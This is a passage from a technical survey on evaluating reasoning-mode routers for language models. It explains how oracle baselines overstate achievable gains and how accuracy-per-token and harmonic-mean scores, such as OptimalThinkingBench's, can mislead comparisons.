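With two modes, the difference between the oracle's accuracy and the true limit is the chance that the better mode fails multiplied by the chance that the other succeeds. It is 25 points when both succeed half the time, but only 2.5 when they succeed 95% and 50% of the time. The difference grows with more options. Ten options that each succeed 10% of the time give an oracle accuracy of 65%, when the true limit is 10%. In data from 11 open models, Chen found differences of 0.4 points on GSM8K, 3.5 on MATH-500 and 5.1 on GPQA-Diamond.

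Running each mode several times and picking the one with the higher success rate helps, but some of the bias remains, because the mode with the higher rate is often just the luckier one. In the example with two equal modes, this oracle scores about 60% with eight runs per mode and 57% with 16. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) gives an approximation for $L$ equally good options with $G$ runs each, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one score:

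$$\text{bias} \approx \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln L}{G}}.$$

(It overstates the bias when there are only two options, giving 21 points for the eight-run case instead of 10.)

Picking the mode using half of the runs and scoring it on the other half avoids inflating the score. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) did this for an oracle that chose how many answers to sample on each science question. With up to 32 samples, splitting the runs lowered the oracle's score by 2.2 points for one model and 2.6 for the other. A separate check estimated the inflation at 4 to 5 points, so the oracle's apparent improvement of 14 to 17 points over a single answer was probably closer to 10 to 14.

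Overestimating the oracle's gain makes a good router look poor when a paper reports the share of that gain the router captures. It also makes routers seem worth building when they aren't. In *RouteAudit*, the oracle's advantage over the best fixed choice was only 0.011 to 0.017, and the study treated 0.01 as the smallest meaningful difference. *RouteAudit* trained 480 routers despite this small advantage, and now recommends measuring it before training any.

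### Scores that combine accuracy and cost

Combining accuracy and token use into a single number is convenient, but it assumes a trade-off between them that may not match the operator's. The crudest such number is accuracy divided by tokens. On Seed-OSS-36B, the short mode gets about 30 accuracy points per 1,000 tokens and the long mode under 4, so this ratio favors the short mode even when the budget covers the long mode on every question. Hu and colleagues instead average a router's accuracy over a range of costs. This is fairer, but the average can hide the fact that a router does well only at budgets the operator doesn't have.

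Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *OptimalThinkingBench*, around such a score. It has 1,460 simple questions, such as how many centimetres there are in a metre, and 610 hard puzzles and competition problems. On the simple questions, they count a correct answer only if it used fewer than $t$ reasoning tokens, and average the result over every $t$ up to 1,000. A correct answer that used $k$ reasoning tokens therefore earns about $1 - k/1{,}000$, or nothing if $k$ is above 1,000.

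This is a penalty of one correct answer per 1,000 tokens, about 33 times the penalty in the example with questions A to D. In the long mode, Qwen3-8B got 98.1% of the simple questions right but scored only 16.3 because it averaged 1,588 reasoning tokens. The score does not penalize tokens on the hard half. It also does not penalize worked steps in the answer on either half, since only tokens marked as reasoning count.

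The final score is the harmonic mean of the two halves, $2ab/(a+b)$, which is high only when both are high. Of 33 models, OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 71.1, and the best open model was GPT-OSS-120B at 68.3. Methods that shorten reasoning lowered accuracy on the hard half in five of six tests. The exception was AdaptThink, which raised one model's score from 24.5 to 38.3, but it saved only 37% of tokens on simple questions outside mathematics, compared with 82% on simple mathematics questions.

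A router that sorted questions into simple and complex raised the average score of the Qwen3 models to 46.9, from 24.3 in the long mode and 23.7 in the short one. The score is a harmonic mean, which is low when any component is low, so even a coin flip between the modes would score about 39, by a calculation from the published averages. The router's lead of about 8 points over the coin flip is a better measure of how well it sorts questions than its 23-point lead over the long mode. It still used an average of 876 reasoning tokens on simple questions, 57% of what the long mode used.

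The benchmark's "oracle" scores 61.2 by using the short mode for the entire simple half and the long mode for the entire hard half, without judging individual questions. Aggarwal and colleagues kept a synthetic simple question only if a model without a reasoning trace answered it correctly in all eight attempts. They kept a hard task type only if a small model with reasoning beat a much larger one without it by over 10 points. These filters leave out most of the questions in between, where a router's choice is hardest.
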